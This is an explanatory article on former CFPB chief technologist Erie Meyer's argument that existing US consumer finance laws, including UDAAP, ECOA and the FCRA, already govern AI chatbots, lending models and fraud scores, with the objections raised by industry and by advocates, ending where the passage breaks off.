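# Erie Meyer's argument that there is no AI exemption from consumer protection law

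## Who Erie Meyer is and which laws she means

Erie Meyer is an American technologist who served as chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from October 2021 until February 2025. The CFPB supervises US consumer finance and enforces the laws governing it. In that role, Meyer argued that lending, credit reporting and consumer protection laws already bind companies that let software make decisions or talk to customers, and that agencies should enforce those laws without waiting for Congress to write new ones for AI. The phrase "there is no AI exemption," which summarizes this position, comes from another official, and Meyer's own wording was slightly different.

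Meyer's first government job was with the attorney general of Ohio, for whom she wrote open-source consumer protection software during the financial crisis, according to the Center for Law and the Economy's *Erie Meyer*. She then joined the team that launched the CFPB in 2011 and helped create its consumer complaint system. Later she co-founded the US Digital Service, a White House unit that modernizes government services, and wrote its first line of code. She then spent nearly three and a half years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces general consumer protection and competition law. She advised one of its commissioners, Rohit Chopra, on technology before becoming chief technologist and director of policy planning for its chair, Lina Khan. Chopra took over the CFPB in the fall of 2021, and Lamar Johnson of the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that October that Meyer would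 join him.

Meyer is not a lawyer. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Erie Meyer* lists her degree as journalism and government. Her full title at the CFPB was "Chief Technologist and Senior Advisor to the Director," and the director made the policy decisions. When the CFPB wrote to the Treasury about AI in August 2024, she and its general counsel, Seth Frotman, both signed the letter. Her statements about the law therefore carry the agency's legal view, while her own expertise was in how the systems work. She left the CFPB on February 7, 2025. A week later, in *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer*, Meyer (2025) warned a federal court that the bureau's databases faced deletion. The declaration was part of a staff union's case against the bureau's new acting director. She is now a senior fellow at Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy, and EPIC's *Erie Meyer* lists earlier fellowships at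 Vanderbilt and Georgetown.

### Where the slogan comes from

On April 25, 2023, four agencies issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems: the CFPB, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination. The FTC (2023) press release quoted Khan as saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The CFPB (2023) release included the same line and a quotation from Chopra, and O'Brien (2023) also attributed the line to Khan in an Associated Press report on the announcement.

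The sentence does not appear in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. Its four signatories, including Chopra and Clarke, wrote more drily that "existing legal authorities apply" to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices." They defined such systems broadly as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows or help people complete tasks or make decisions. Most of the rest of the statement lists what each agency had already done. According to a closing note, the document creates no new rights or obligations and nobody can enforce it.

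Lawyers at WilmerHale (2023) concluded in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* that the statement broke no new ground. They also took it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. The first point is hard to dispute, given the closing note. But restating old law had some use in the spring of 2023, when many people assumed that no law covered AI. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Lewis (2023), in *Regulators take aim at rapidly developing AI technology to protect consumers*, that the idea of AI as "entirely unregulated" was "not really true," and he called the statement a positive first step. The EEOC (2025) posted a longer version that names nine agencies, including the departments of Labor, Education and Homeland Security.

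Officials worded the claim in different ways. At the launch, Chopra spoke only of civil rights law, which he said had no exemption for new technologies that discriminate unlawfully (*Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*). That November, he told a meeting of foreign regulators that existing laws had no "fancy new technology" carveout, though he allowed that "many new approaches may be necessary" (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*). He was less keen on a new AI agency, which he said would be hard to create because AI cuts across so many areas of law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Director Chopra Addresses Potential for AI to Give Enormous Power* (2023).

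Meyer gave her version of the argument on June 13, 2023, in an interview about bank chatbots, Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues*. "There's no exclusion in law for specific technologies," she said, when it comes to firms "meeting their existing obligations." She applied this to "all existing consumer finance law" and gave one example, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Consumer finance law includes many statutes, but the CFPB's August 2024 letter bases its account of AI mainly on three, which have quite different tests.

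### Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices

The broadest of the three is the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. It forbids unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). The ban applies to companies that offer consumer financial products and to their service providers.

Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), a practice is "unfair" only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh that injury. The CFPB may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the main ground for finding it.

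The same section does not define "deceptive," and regulators use a test from older FTC practice. A statement, omission or practice must mislead the consumer or be likely to, and the consumer must interpret it reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, which The NewsLINK Group (2022), a trade publisher, explains as meaning that it "is likely to affect a consumer's decision." Meyer told Marketplace about a complaint in which a chatbot promised a customer that a transfer had gone through. It had not, and the bank charged the customer a fee. Taken at face value, those facts satisfy every element of the test, none of which depends on whether a clerk or a program made the promise.

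A practice is "abusive" if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

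The definition does not require substantial injury or a weighing of benefits, so an agency can in principle prove abuse where it could not prove unfairness. The CFPB suggested in April 2023 that the ban would apply to a company that used AI to obscure important features of a product or to exploit gaps in customers' understanding.

### Discrimination and reasons in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants on the basis of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. It also requires creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. The CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the act, defines a credit transaction to include servicing and debt collection, so the CFPB letter extended the ban on discrimination to customer service functions such as the options a company offers to borrowers in difficulty.

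One legal form of discrimination is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Another is disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Disparate impact is the more likely problem with statistical models, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can still use other data that correlate with it. If a model's results differ between groups, a regulator can ask whether the lender looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap. The 2024 letter told lenders to test for both forms of discrimination and to search for such alternatives. It is now disputed whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the CFPB has reversed its position on the question.

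The duty to give reasons is more concrete. A creditor has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, and the reasons in this "adverse action notice" must be specific. Under the text of Regulation B in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a creditor cannot simply cite "internal standards" or report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored," and that the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the factor looks odd to the applicant, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile."

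The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

It also describes how a creditor can pick the reasons from a scoring system. In one accepted method, the creditor works out the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, subtracts the refused applicant's points from those averages, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A second method uses the averages for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar." The arithmetic is simple for a scorecard in which every factor has its own points, but picking the reasons is much harder for a machine-learning model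 in which hundreds of variables interact. Much of the later argument about AI in lending is about that difficulty.

### Credit reports and data vendors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs the collection, accuracy and use of consumer reports, and nearly all of its rules depend on what counts as a consumer report. The U.S. Code defines one as any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used, or collected as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the act lists. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to third parties, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis.

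The definition of a consumer report covers many kinds of information but excludes a company's report of its own dealings with a customer. A bank that runs a model on its own account records therefore doesn't produce a consumer report, but a vendor that gathers data from many places and sells scores to banks may well produce one. The CFPB letter argued that "fraud screening" vendors, many of which advertise machine learning, were "typically" subject to the FCRA because their scores help determine who gets a product.

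A consumer reporting agency must use reasonable procedures to make its consumer reports as accurate as possible. If a consumer disputes an item, both the agency and the furnisher (the bank or other company that supplied the data) must investigate. A creditor that refuses credit based even partly on outside information must disclose that it did. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

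This notice does not replace the one under ECOA. A lender that tells an applicant "we used your credit report" has met part of its FCRA duty but must still give the specific reasons for the refusal. The FCRA's definition of adverse action also covers refusals of insurance and employment, so it is the only one of the three laws that applies to algorithmic scores in hiring as well as in consumer finance.

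### From statute to enforcement

The government applies these tests to companies through several layers of action, and some of the sharpest disagreements about Meyer's position are about which layer is in question.

Congress writes a statute, and an agency cannot repeal it. A rule is binding law that an agency writes under a power the statute grants, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The CFPB has just rewritten one such rule, Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau proposed the change in November 2025, received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the text as proposed in April 2026. The new version took effect on July 21, 2026, and removes disparate impact from the regulation. ECOA itself has not changed, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows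 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of it.

Guidance is an agency's published reading of existing law. It creates no new legal duty, and an agency can issue or withdraw it quickly. The CFPB has issued guidance as compliance bulletins, advisory opinions, interpretive rules and, more recently, circulars, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025). On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists its 2022 and 2023 circulars on explaining credit decisions among them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) notes that none of the bureau's stated reasons concerned the merits of any document, and describes the withdrawal as a stay pending review. A lender that refuses credit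 must still give specific reasons, because ECOA and Regulation B require it, but the lender no longer has the bureau's opinion on how that duty applies to a complex model.

Supervision and enforcement are the layers where an agency looks at a particular company. In supervision, examiners visit routinely, ask for records and can press for changes without publicly accusing anyone. In a lending example from the CFPB letter, examiners who saw disparities between groups went on to assess whether the company had searched for less discriminatory models. In an enforcement case, the agency formally accuses a company and has to show that the company's conduct meets each element of the legal test. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also bring some of these cases.

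Most of Meyer's own work was in this area. The March 2024 *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer* reported that technologists were taking part in the bureau's examinations and investigations to assess the use of algorithms and AI in lending and to look for "dark patterns," interface designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make.

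## Meyer's case for enforcing the laws already in force

Meyer made her case mainly in the June 2023 interview with Marketplace and the August 2024 letter, which was the CFPB's response to a Treasury request for information about AI in financial services. She spoke for herself in the interview, but Frotman also signed the letter, so readers can't tell from its text which parts of the reasoning began with her. The letter is consistent with the interview and includes several steps of the argument that she left out there.

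### From existing duties to equal treatment

Meyer's argument starts from the duties that consumer finance laws set for companies that lend, collect debts or hold people's money. These duties cover acts such as refusing a loan or answering a question about an account. Refusing a loan is the lender's act, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. When Marketplace asked about "neobanks," which have no branches and rely heavily on automated service, Meyer declined to single them out. She said any firm that bets on cutting corners in customer service "should be ready for any legal liability" that follows.

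Congress could have exempted new technology from these duties but did not. The CFPB concluded in the letter that regulators have a "legal mandate" to enforce existing rules for all technologies. Agencies still choose which cases to bring, so the mandate can only mean that they may not treat any technology as exempt.

The bureau's most demanding conclusion was that a firm should not use a new technology it cannot manage lawfully. A bank with an unreliable chatbot might comply just by putting more people on the phones. A lender, however, could have to give up an accurate model because nobody can explain its refusals. In that case the duty to give reasons effectively bans some kinds of model, and the letter makes no exception for those that do a lot of good.

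The rest of the argument is about competition. Suppose that testing a model and writing accurate notices costs one lender $10 per application, and a rival skips both. If nobody enforces the law, the rival can undercut the careful lender by up to $10 without offering a better loan. The CFPB called ignoring the law and waiting for the legal system to catch up the "Uber" model of consumer finance. Enforcing the law against every firm removes the advantage, so firms have more reason to spend money on the product than on evasion.

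The bureau objected to special waivers for the same reason. It had previously run "sandboxes," in which a company could try out a product under relaxed rules, and had issued no-action letters, in which the agency said it did not intend to pursue a company over a particular product. According to the 2024 letter, these programs sometimes waived protections provided by Congress, including those against discrimination, and often gave one company an edge without much wider benefit to consumers. Some firms advertised the approvals as official endorsements. The letter gives no figures for any of this, so it is better evidence of why the bureau changed its policy than of how the programs performed.

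The CFPB applied the same principle to products that have little to do with AI. It proposed to treat many paycheck advances as loans, and it treated "buy now, pay later" companies as credit card providers. In each case, the bureau looked mainly at what the product did for the customer, not what the company called it.

### A chatbot that gives the wrong answer

Meyer gave the Marketplace interview a week after the bureau published the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report on automated customer service. All ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots, and the report puts the number of people who used one in 2022 at over 98 million, or about 37% of the population. (The estimate comes from the research firm Insider Intelligence. Since 98 million is closer to 30% of everyone in the country, the percentage presumably refers to adults.)

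Many of these chatbots were rule-based, meaning they matched a customer's words to a menu or a list of keywords and returned a preset reply. A customer whose problem was not on the list could get stuck in what the CFPB called a "doom loop." Chatbots built on large language models can handle freer conversation, but they can also generate false information. Meyer cited Senate testimony by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users need to check what the models tell them. She replied that a bank's customers expect correct information, and that "in many cases, it's actually the law."

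Meyer proposed that banks ask whether their chatbot might give an answer "that you would never let a bank teller say out loud." The comparison has a legal basis. In a blog post about the report, the CFPB noted that it had repeatedly found UDAAP violations where companies gave customers inaccurate information, including when human representatives did so.

In the earlier example, a chatbot told a customer that funds had moved when they had not, and the resulting fee might have been $35. The false confirmation meets the test for deception, but the other two UDAAP tests require more facts.

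The first element of unfairness is substantial injury. One $35 fee is a small loss, but regulators can count small losses to many people as substantial, so the bureau would need to know how often this happened. The customer must also have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury. The bank might reply that she could have checked her balance, but she had already asked the bank, and it had told her the transfer was complete.

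The agency then weighs the benefits, and the result depends on which practice it challenges. Charging a fee after falsely confirming a transfer has almost no benefits to weigh against the harm, while using a chatbot offers instant answers at any hour and lower costs, among other benefits. The CFPB report cites a 2017 forecast by Juniper Research that chatbots would save about $0.70 per interaction. At that rate, one wrongful $35 fee in every 50 conversations would cost customers as much as the bank saved. However, the statute counts only benefits to consumers or competition, and the CFPB argued that banks pass on less of their savings where competition is weak.

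Abuse would be hard to prove from a single mistake, because one mistake is weak evidence that the bank took unreasonable advantage of the customer. The case would be much stronger if the bank's records showed that managers knew about the false confirmations and kept collecting the fees.

Doom loops fit the teller comparison less well, since the chatbot may never say anything false. In one complaint in the report, a customer tried to pay a credit card bill on its due date. The virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles," and the customer expected a late fee. Deception is a poor fit here, but unfairness is plausible, and the CFPB's blog post mentions earlier violations by companies that failed to fix customers' payment problems. A chatbot can also miss a customer's attempt to dispute a charge because she did not use the expected words, and the bank may then fail to carry out a legally required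 investigation.

The complaints are good evidence that these failures happen, but they don't reliably show how often. Customers wrote them, and the fund-transfer complaint that Meyer described is not among the eight that the report quotes. Seven of those eight predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most of them probably concern older chatbots. The CFPB also noted that the report was not an interpretation of any law.

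Surveys do not settle the matter either. The American Bankers Association told Fox Business that 95% of Americans were happy with their bank's customer service, but that figure covers branches and phone lines as well as chatbots. In a survey cited in the CFPB report, 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, though the survey was not specific to banks. Marketplace reported that 87% of low- and moderate-income people surveyed by the nonprofit Commonwealth preferred talking to a human. People can prefer a human and still be satisfied with their bank, so all of these figures may be right.

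### A lending model with unequal results

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. The ratio of the two rates is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and some lenders borrow that threshold. ECOA sets no numerical limit. The gap is a reason to look more closely, but it does not by itself prove discrimination.

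A disparate impact claim also requires a policy that caused the gap. The CFPB argued in the letter that the decision to use an algorithm can be that policy. It cited *Huskey v. State Farm*, a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in Illinois let homeowners pursue a claim about an insurer's automated tools. The court had not yet decided whether State Farm discriminated.

The next step is the search for a less discriminatory alternative. In a manual search, the lender removes or replaces a factor, retrains the model and compares the results. In an automated search, software can look for models that keep both the prediction error and the gap small, for example by minimizing

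prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)

where λ sets how heavily the gap counts. At λ = 0 the software ignores the gap, and raising λ usually produces a smaller gap and a larger error. Suppose that the lender's search produces these results:

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | Approved loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 5.0% |
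| Same model without occupation | 59% | 51% | 0.86 | 5.1% |
| Model with a high λ | 56% | 54% | 0.96 | 7.0% |

The second model closes nearly half the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, so a lender would struggle to justify keeping the first. The third is harder to judge, because a lender could reasonably argue that a 7% default rate defeats the purpose of the model. In its letter, the bureau told lenders to adopt such alternatives as well as search for them, but did not specify how much accuracy they must give up.

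The duty to give reasons applies whether or not ECOA covers disparate impact. Suppose the lender, using the current model, refuses a woman whose score is 30 points below the average for applicants who barely passed. Her occupation accounts for 14 of those points, her short time at her address for 9 and her card balances for 7. The lender must list her occupation as a reason.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) covers almost the same case. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB warns that if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would likely break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. The lender has to change the form or write in the real reason. Similarly, if a lender cuts a customer's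 credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of store or goods.

With a more complex model, the lender may not know why the applicant lost the 30 points. Her occupation might matter only in combination with her address, for example. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is not a defense. Lenders often use software after the decision to estimate each factor's contribution. According to a footnote in the circular, such estimates only approximate the model, and the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. One partial check is to change the applicant's occupation, run the model again and see whether her score changes by about as much as the estimate implies.

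According to the CFPB, the notices help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and they discourage discrimination because lenders know they will have to explain their decisions. A lender that honestly reports "occupation" as a reason has met its duty to explain, but the CFPB cautioned in its 2023 circular that using a disclosed factor may still be unlawful discrimination.

Meyer is connected to the two circulars through the 2024 letter, which relied on the bureau's guidance on both points. Neither circular can be traced to her as its author.

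### Fraud scores as consumer reports

Banks also buy scores that estimate whether an applicant is a fraudster. The CFPB reasoned in the letter that the FCRA covers the vendors of these scores because a score that helps determine who gets a product is an assessment of creditworthiness.

Suppose a vendor scores an applicant as high risk because her phone number is new, and the bank turns her down. If the FCRA applies, the bank must name the vendor, and she can ask the vendor for her file and dispute any errors. Otherwise, she may never learn that the score exists.

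The weakest step in the argument is the one from fraud to creditworthiness. A fraud score estimates whether an applicant is who she claims to be or intends to deceive the bank, while a credit score estimates whether she will repay. The bureau could have done without that step, since the FCRA's definition also covers information about a person's character and personal characteristics. But it did need the score to help decide eligibility. That is easy to show when a bank rejects an application, but harder when a score only flags a suspicious payment on an existing account. The bureau allowed for such cases by writing in its letter only that the FCRA "typically" applies.

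The letter also warned that fighting fraud is never an excuse for breaking the law, and cited the bureau's 2023 case against Citi for discriminating against Armenian Americans. Citi's employees, not an algorithm, had treated certain surnames as a sign of fraud, so here too the bureau wanted to hold software to a rule that applied to people.

### Why enforcement needs technologists and whistleblowers

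Customers notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer, and some complain. When a lender uses a model to refuse a loan, the borrower sees only her own decision and notice, so she cannot compare approval rates between groups or find out whether the lender rejected a fairer model. Someone with access to the company's data has to do that, so Meyer brought in people who knew how to read it.

The bureau first appealed to people inside the companies. In December 2021, two months after Meyer arrived, the CFPB redesigned its whistleblower page, which it had tested with tech workers. The announcement, an unsigned post in the first person, urged "engineers, data scientists and others" who knew of discrimination or other misconduct to report it. Fair lending experts and technologists would assess the tips in their fields. The post cited a study of more than two million mortgage applicants in which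 lenders were more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic families than similar white families. That gap alone doesn't show whether an algorithm caused it, which is one reason to seek evidence from the people who build the models.

The bureau also began hiring, and from February 2022 a pilot program placed data scientists in its supervision and enforcement teams. In a later CFPB recruitment post, *Technologists wanted*, the chief technologist announced that the program would also hire designers, product managers and engineers. Designers would look for dark patterns, product and data specialists would study how companies used personal data in lending, and software engineers would look for failures in banks' aging computer systems. The chief technologist promised applicants a chance to get past "theoretical discussions of how AI could be used some day."

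In a Lawfare podcast, Meyer suggested that when an investigation has no technologist, the company may offer a sample "designed to prove to you that we're not doing anything wrong." In the lending example, a lender could choose a month in which the two groups' approval rates happened to be close, and a lawyer might not know which other records to request.

By March 2024, the program had become part of the bureau's stated strategy. In *Enhancing Agency Capabilities to Address Transformative Technologies*, Chopra and Meyer (2024) set a short-term goal of placing more technologists across the bureau's core work. They also promised more research on new technologies and, where appropriate, more guidance for companies. Technologists had already contributed to the chatbot report, according to an interview in Axios' *Why the CFPB cares about tech and AI* (2023). The CFPB's *Bringing tech enforcers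 together to protect consumers* describes briefings on algorithmic harms for federal agencies, state attorneys general and insurance commissioners, along with a guide to hiring technologists. These announcements do not report how many people the bureau hired or which cases depended on their work.

### "Every law is an AI law"

Meyer kept making the argument after she left the government. In a 2025 interview with Politico, she discussed how existing consumer protection laws apply to AI and how chatbots could violate financial regulations, according to the Benton Institute's *5 questions for Erie Meyer*.

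In 2023, Meyer had spoken only of consumer finance law, but by June 2026 her wording was broader. On a call about her article on AI companies' liability, she challenged people who ask which laws should govern AI someday to consider that "every law is an AI law." She added that no existing law has an exception for technology that is "really complex" (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability, Public Safety*, 2026).

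The slogan is too broad if taken literally. A law can have no exception for AI and still not cover a particular use of it, such as a bank's in-house model under the FCRA. An enforcer has to show that the company's conduct fits the law's definitions. Meyer put it more carefully when she said that, when people tell her something should be illegal, she often wonders whether "it might actually already be illegal."

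Meyer's main example on the call was credit. When her mother was young, she could not have a credit card account in her own name. Congress later passed laws that, as Meyer put it, bar lenders from denying someone credit based on a black-box decision they cannot explain. ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial but does not mention black boxes. The CFPB inferred the rule against unexplainable decisions in its 2022 circular. Meyer called this kind of work "activating dormant authority."

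Meyer also did not want to rely on lawsuits alone. She compared a lawsuit to a fire truck coming to the house, and a routine bank examination to a smoke detector. The CFPB's supervision division had an "extraordinary AI team" that could audit companies' systems. With federal work stagnating, she looked to states and cities, where technologists from the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department had found new jobs.

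## Objections from industry and from advocates of new AI law

Few critics of this approach mention Meyer by name. Banks and their lawyers objected to how the CFPB worked under Chopra, often for reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the consumer groups that want new AI laws agree with her that existing laws apply, but think they leave too much out. Both camps complain that the bureau never told lenders clearly how to test a model for discrimination.

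### Policy by guidance

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to seek public comment on binding rules but not on guidance, so the CFPB could issue its circulars without doing so.

If the agency that examines a bank publishes a view of what the law requires, the bank will usually comply, because the alternative is a dispute with its regulator. The guidance then changes behavior much as a rule would, but nobody outside the agency has had a chance to point out its costs or mistakes.

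The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, made this complaint in a letter to Chopra that June, though none of its four examples involved AI. One was the bureau's revised procedures for in-house hearings, which took effect six weeks before the deadline for comments. The American Bankers Association reminded Chopra in another letter that he had promised to "dramatically increase" guidance, and complained about the "steady stream" that followed.

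Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) made the same charge against the AI circulars in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, arguing that the September 2023 circular created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. The official commentary on Regulation B gives this view some support, because it accepts a factor as broad as "length of residence," whereas the circular treats "purchasing history" as probably too vague. If a model uses 400 categories of purchases, each of which lowers an applicant's score by a fraction of a point, neither document makes clear how broadly the lender may group them.

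The CFPB answered that the duty was already in the text of ECOA and Regulation B, on which it based the circular. This is a strong answer to a lender that ticks the wrong box, since a false reason violates the regulation with or without a circular. The answer is weaker on how much detail a true reason needs, because there the bureau was choosing among plausible readings, and public comments might have helped it choose.

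A bank that disagrees with a circular can also make its case in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024, judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. But a company has to be willing to become the test case, and most would rather settle. Industry complains about settlements because an agency can use the same legal theory in one after another without a judge ever examining it.

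### *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*

In one dispute, the trade groups did go to court, over a March 2022 update to the CFPB's examination manual that treated discrimination as a kind of unfair practice. ECOA covers only credit, so the update would have extended checks for discrimination to products such as deposit accounts. Examiners could, for example, have asked whether using a model to choose which checking accounts to close led to more closures for one racial group. The update was not specifically about AI, but it told companies to monitor all their decision-making processes, and examiners could already demand records about software and algorithms.

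The Chamber, the American Bankers Association and five other groups sued in the Eastern District of Texas that September. Fourteen states supported them. The groups set out their reasoning most fully on appeal, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Appellees' Brief* (2024). The Dodd-Frank Act directs the bureau to protect consumers from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices "and from discrimination," which they argued suggests that Congress considered these separate. They added that laws against discrimination specify the protected groups and the defenses available to companies, while the unfairness provision specifies neither. The groups estimated that compliance would cost each affected member more than $1 million a year.

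The CFPB had cited settlements in which the Department of Transportation treated discrimination as unfair. The trade groups replied that the companies involved had never contested the theory and that no court had approved it.

Judge J. Campbell Barker ruled for the trade groups on September 8, 2023. He found that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional and that its power over unfair practices did not extend to discrimination as such. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, he based the second finding on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to give an agency a power of great significance. *Final Judgment* (Barker, 2023) struck down the update and barred the bureau from acting on its interpretation against any member of the plaintiff groups.

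The textual argument is good but not conclusive. In a blog post, the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out that many people regard deception as a form of unfairness, even though Congress lists the two separately. The group added that the judge had overlooked statements by bureau staff rejecting disparate impact as a test of unfairness. The trade groups had some reason to doubt those assurances, because the manual warned against practices with "disproportionately adverse impacts." After the ruling, the CFPB stressed that the law forbids acts that cause "substantial and unavoidable harm" (Insurance Journal, 2023). On that view, discrimination that causes such harm can be unfair.

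The ruling has narrower effects than its tone suggests:

- The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding in a separate case in 2024, which removed one of the two grounds.
- The judge did not decide whether the bureau should have taken public comments, so the case never tested the complaint about policy by guidance.
- The trade groups themselves told the appeals court that the bureau could still act against a discriminatory practice that otherwise met the definition of unfairness. The judgment only stops it from treating discrimination as unfair in itself.
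- No appeals court ruled on the question. The parties agreed to drop the appeal, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed it on May 1, 2025, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Agrees to Dismiss CFPB’s UDAAP Examination Manual Appeal* (2025).

The ruling does not undermine Meyer's basic claim, because the judge exempted no technology and his reasoning would apply equally to a branch manager who closed accounts by hand. But it shows a risk in what she later called "activating dormant authority." The major questions doctrine makes judges suspicious of an agency that finds a large new power in an old statute, so more ambitious uses of old authority are more likely to fail. Requiring lenders to give true reasons for refusing credit is fairly safe because ECOA already requires reasons, but using the word "unfair" to police discrimination in every financial product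 was much riskier.

### No written standard for testing

The trade groups also complained in their brief that the CFPB had not explained how companies should assess their practices for discrimination. Some of the bureau's allies made a similar complaint about lending, where its authority was much clearer. In *The CFPB Has An Opportunity*, Blower and Rust (2024) asked the bureau to specify in writing what counts as adequate testing for disparate impact under ECOA. Adam Rust directs financial services at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of nearly 250 consumer groups, and Brad Blower runs a financial inclusion consultancy.

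The bureau had asked for comments on the subject more than three years earlier. Lenders and advocates both wanted to know which testing methods were acceptable, when a lender should search for a less discriminatory alternative, and how large a gap between groups would call for further review. Blower and Rust found no written answer apart from the two circulars. A senior official had told several conferences that "rigorous searches" for alternatives mattered. The research group FinRegLab found that companies were relying on their own judgment because there was no federal guidance.

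According to Blower and Rust, the silence favored large banks and the companies most willing to take risks. Smaller lenders would not hire staff and build models without knowing what the bureau would accept. Their caution also hurt consumers, because some of those models might have reached people with little or no credit history.

They suspected that the CFPB held back mainly because it feared a lawsuit from trade associations. More speculatively, they suggested that it did not want to guide the industry step by step and that some people feared lenders would game a published threshold. The worry about gaming is reasonable. In the earlier lending example, the current model had an approval ratio of 0.75, and dropping occupation raised it to 0.86 with almost no downside. If the bureau had declared 0.80 acceptable, the lender could have made a smaller change, stopped at 0.81 and ignored the better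 model.

To get around this, Blower and Rust suggested that the CFPB could publish anonymous case studies from its examinations, showing which searches it found adequate and how lenders had balanced fairness against accuracy. These reports would be harder to challenge in court than a rule and harder for lenders to game than a numerical standard.

The August 2024 letter partly answered them by putting the call for such searches in writing, but it still set no standard for judging the results. Industry could therefore consistently complain of both too much guidance and too little clarity. A formal rule could have addressed both complaints, but it would have taken longer and, as the bureau presumably knew, might have faced another court challenge in Texas.

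### Harms that the old laws miss

Some legal scholars think discrimination law would still fail in certain cases even if the bureau had published everything Blower and Rust wanted. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made the best-known version of this argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which concerns employment. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a business need. A model built to predict job performance will often pass that test because it predicts well, even if it learned from records that reflect past prejudice.

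The same thing can happen in lending. If lenders once charged group B higher interest, its members would have defaulted more often because their loans were harder to repay. A model trained on those defaults would rate the group as riskier, and for similar loans it might even be right. The CFPB's remedy, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, helps only if some fairer model works about as well, and there may be no such model when past lending was unfair.

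In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas argue that a notice can reveal which factors counted against an applicant without giving her any way to judge whether they should have. To find that out, someone has to examine the choices the developers made in building the model. Meyer's side can reply that bureau examiners could demand records of those choices and her technologists could read them. But this depends on the regulator choosing to look, which the applicant cannot make it do.

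Consumer Reports (2025) wants legislation that would give people more power of their own. Its demands cover automated systems that make or influence important decisions about people, and most go beyond the laws Meyer relies on:

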